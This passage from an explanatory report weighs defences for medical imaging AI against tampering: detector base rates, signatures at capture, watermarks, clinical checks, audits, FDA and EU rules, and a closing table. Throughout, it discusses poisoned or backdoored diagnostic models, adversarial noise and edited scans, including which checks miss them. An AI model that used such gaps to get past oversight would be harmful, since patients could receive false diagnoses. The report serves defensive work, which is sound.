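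*rs* / ( *rs* + (1 − *r*)*f* )

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report an average detection rate of 94.8% and an average false-alarm rate of 3.0%. If 1 image in 10,000 were manipulated, only about 1 alert in 317 would be real at those rates. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 10,000. None of these experiments used enough unaltered images to measure a rate that low.

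Accuracy alone is a poor guide for a hospital. The 90.0% that Joel and colleagues report for ResNet on brain MRI could mean either no false alarms or false alarms on a fifth of ordinary scans.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and the true rate is unknown. It may be far lower in most hospitals, which would make a larger share of alerts false, and higher among images that a clinic under suspicion sends to an insurer. If 1 in 100 of those images were altered, the same 99% detector would produce 9,900 real alerts and 9,900 false ones per million images. Half the alerts would be real, so an investigator could use them.

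A second detector could also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, both would flag about 98 altered scans and 100 genuine ones. But the two detectors would probably make mistakes on the same unusual scans, so the real gain would be smaller. A better option would be to follow each alert with a simple check of a different kind, such as having software fetch the original from the scanner and compare the two files.

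### Proving where a file came from

A hash lets software check whether an image has changed without needing the original. The scanner calculates the hash when it saves the file, and anyone can recalculate it later. If even one pixel has changed, the two hashes will almost certainly differ. But an attacker who can edit the image may also be able to replace the stored hash.

The scanner creates a digital signature from the scan's hash using a private key, a long number that no other device has. The PACS or the diagnostic software uses a matching public key to confirm that the signature belongs to that hash. An attacker can calculate a new hash for an edited scan but can't sign it without the private key.

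Checking digital signatures would have exposed edits made between the scanner's workstation and the PACS, where Mirsky and colleagues gained access in a working hospital, provided the scanner or workstation had already signed the images. Signature checks would catch added noise as easily as an edited tumour and would cause hardly any false alarms, so the base-rate problem mostly disappears.

A digital signature shows only that an image file hasn't changed since the machine signed it, not that the image was accurate. It can't reveal a sticker on the lens, ink on the skin or a corrupted model, and an attacker who controls the scanner's computer can alter the image before the computer signs it. The FDA's current guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), likewise states that cryptographic schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity".

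A scan's digital signature should cover the patient's identity and the date as well as the pixels. Otherwise, someone can put another patient's validly signed scan under the wrong name. Compressing or resizing a scan breaks the signature, so the hospital has to keep the signed original. The software must also refuse or flag unsigned files, or an attacker will remove the signature. A hospital with older scanners that can't sign images would then get many warnings about ordinary scans.

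The FDA recommends that devices verify all incoming data and that manufacturers plan how a device should respond when verification fails. It also advises manufacturers to design cryptographic keys so that breaking into one device doesn't reveal the keys of others. It warns against relying on a cyclic redundancy check, a simple code that catches accidental errors but that an attacker can recalculate.

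Manufacturers can sign software as well as images. Checking a model file's signature would reveal if an intruder had replaced the model after installation, but not if it contained a backdoor from poisoned training data, because the manufacturer would have signed the corrupted model without knowing.

A watermark stores information in an image's pixels, so it can stay with the image when someone copies it or strips the file's header. Some watermarks break when anyone edits the image, which exposes the edit. Others survive editing and help show where the image came from. Both kinds alter the image slightly, so their designers would have to show that the change does not affect the radiologist's reading or the model's output.

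After the study of fake X-rays made by ChatGPT, RSNA described invisible watermarks and signatures linked to the technologist who takes the image as recommended solutions, but the study tested neither. An investigator could use the signature to find out whom to ask about a false image, but it would not protect anyone if that technologist were the attacker.

### Checks in the clinic

Clinicians can catch some false results that technical checks miss. The best-studied way to help them do this is to have them record their own reading before they see the software's. In the trials, this gave only partial protection, as did warnings and nudges.

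Independent reading can help against added noise or a corrupted model but not against edited anatomy, which radiologists struggled to spot even after short training. Independent reading also uses up much of the time that AI is meant to save, so a clinic could limit it to cases where a missed disease would be most dangerous.

Radiologists normally compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones, but none of these studies measured how often this exposes an attack. It should work best when an attacker erases a tumour from the image that was plainly visible in earlier scans, since tumours seldom vanish without treatment.

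A second test is probably the strongest check for a single patient, provided it doesn't share the first test's weakness. If a sticker on the lens altered the first photograph, it would also alter a second one taken with the same camera, and running the same model again could trigger the same backdoor. A biopsy, a blood test or another scanner avoids this. But doctors rarely order such tests after a negative result, so they could miss disease that an attack has hidden.

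Auditing a random sample of the negative results costs less than checking them all. If graders check 10% of them, as in the English evaluation, and an attacker falsifies the results of *k* patients, the chance that at least one reaches a grader is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, or 65% for 10 patients and 90% for 22. The grader would still have to recognise that the case was not an ordinary miss. If the attacker had edited the disease out of the image, the grader would agree with the false result.

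National screening programmes have used such audits to control quality, but the studies described here did not test them against deliberate falsification.

### What the FDA and the EU require

American law sets binding rules for a "cyber device", which means one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Congress added them in December 2022 as section 524B of the main food and drug law, and they took effect on March 29, 2023. A manufacturer applying to sell such a device must:

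- submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide patches
- list the software components in the device

The FDA issued its current guidance on these rules on February 3, 2026. Most of its detailed advice, including the advice on signatures, is not binding.

The law applies when a manufacturer submits an application, so it covers a device authorised before March 2023 only if a later change requires a new application. The guidance gives an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections alone as an example of a change unlikely to affect security. A retrained model might fit that description, although retraining is when poisoned images would take effect.

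The FDA deals with attacks on models more directly in a draft guidance of January 2025. In the draft, it asks manufacturers to address data poisoning and "model evasion" (adversarial examples), according to *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* adds that a 2025 document from AAMI, a standards body for medical equipment, explains in detail how to identify such threats for a particular device. SAMD is meant to automate part of that work. Hallajiyan and colleagues argue that manufacturers have a legal reason to do this work, since they may be liable for harm from manipulated input even when the flaw was in another company's camera.

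Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The agency is at an earlier stage with devices based on generative AI, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess their risks and monitor them (FDA, 2026).

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to follow the state of the art in information security and to tell hospitals what protection a device needs against unauthorised access. Article 15 of the AI Act is more specific. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures where appropriate against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

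Those duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 15 sets no minimum score for systems under attack, so much will depend on the technical standards that manufacturers follow.

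### Advice from radiologists' organisations

Two recent American documents, both linked to the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), are sometimes described together as guidelines. One is an August 2025 white paper on cybersecurity, which is meant to replace guidance from 2019, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*.

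Four of its authors presented the advice at SIIM's 2026 meeting. According to Healthcare in Europe, they recommended locked doors, disabled USB ports, prompt updates and continuous monitoring of access logs. Locked doors are important because Mirsky and colleagues needed only 30 seconds beside a scanner's workstation. The presenters also advised hospitals to secure the right to see vendors' logs, and to work backwards through backups after an attack to find when it began. Old backups could also supply the untouched image that an investigator would need to prove tampering.

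The other document is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The college's council approved it in 2026, and under its usual schedule it took effect on October 1. The college's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* calls it the first of its kind. The parameter advises departments to test each model on local images before use, record the installed version, monitor its performance and review harmful events that may involve AI. It also recommends encryption, restricted access and logs for the data that AI tools use.

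These steps are useful against a swapped model or a changed threshold, though local testing would usually miss a backdoor. The document gives no advice on recognising altered images and is explicitly not a legal standard. It recommends that only physicians who can judge the output should use the software, so a competent reader would review each result, a safeguard that autonomous retinal screening in primary care lacks.

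### Which defence covers which attack

In the table, "partly" means a defence works only under the conditions described above. "Corrupted model" covers both poisoned training and later replacement of the model.

| Defence | False signal at the sensor | Noise added to the file | Anatomy edited in the file | Corrupted model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Partly | Partly | No | No | Tested on research models |
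| Noise-based detector | Unknown | Partly | No | No | Tested, but not against an attacker who knew of it |
| Detector for edited tumours | No | No | Partly | No | Tested on one collection of brain scans |
| Signature at capture | No | Yes | Yes | No | Advised |
| Signed model file | No | No | No | Only later replacement | Advised |
| Reading before the AI result | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Tested with wrong advice, not with attacks |
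| Comparison with earlier scans | Partly | No | Partly | No | Normal practice, untested against attacks |
| Second test by other means | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal practice, untested against attacks |
| Random audit of negatives | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Used for quality control, untested against attacks |
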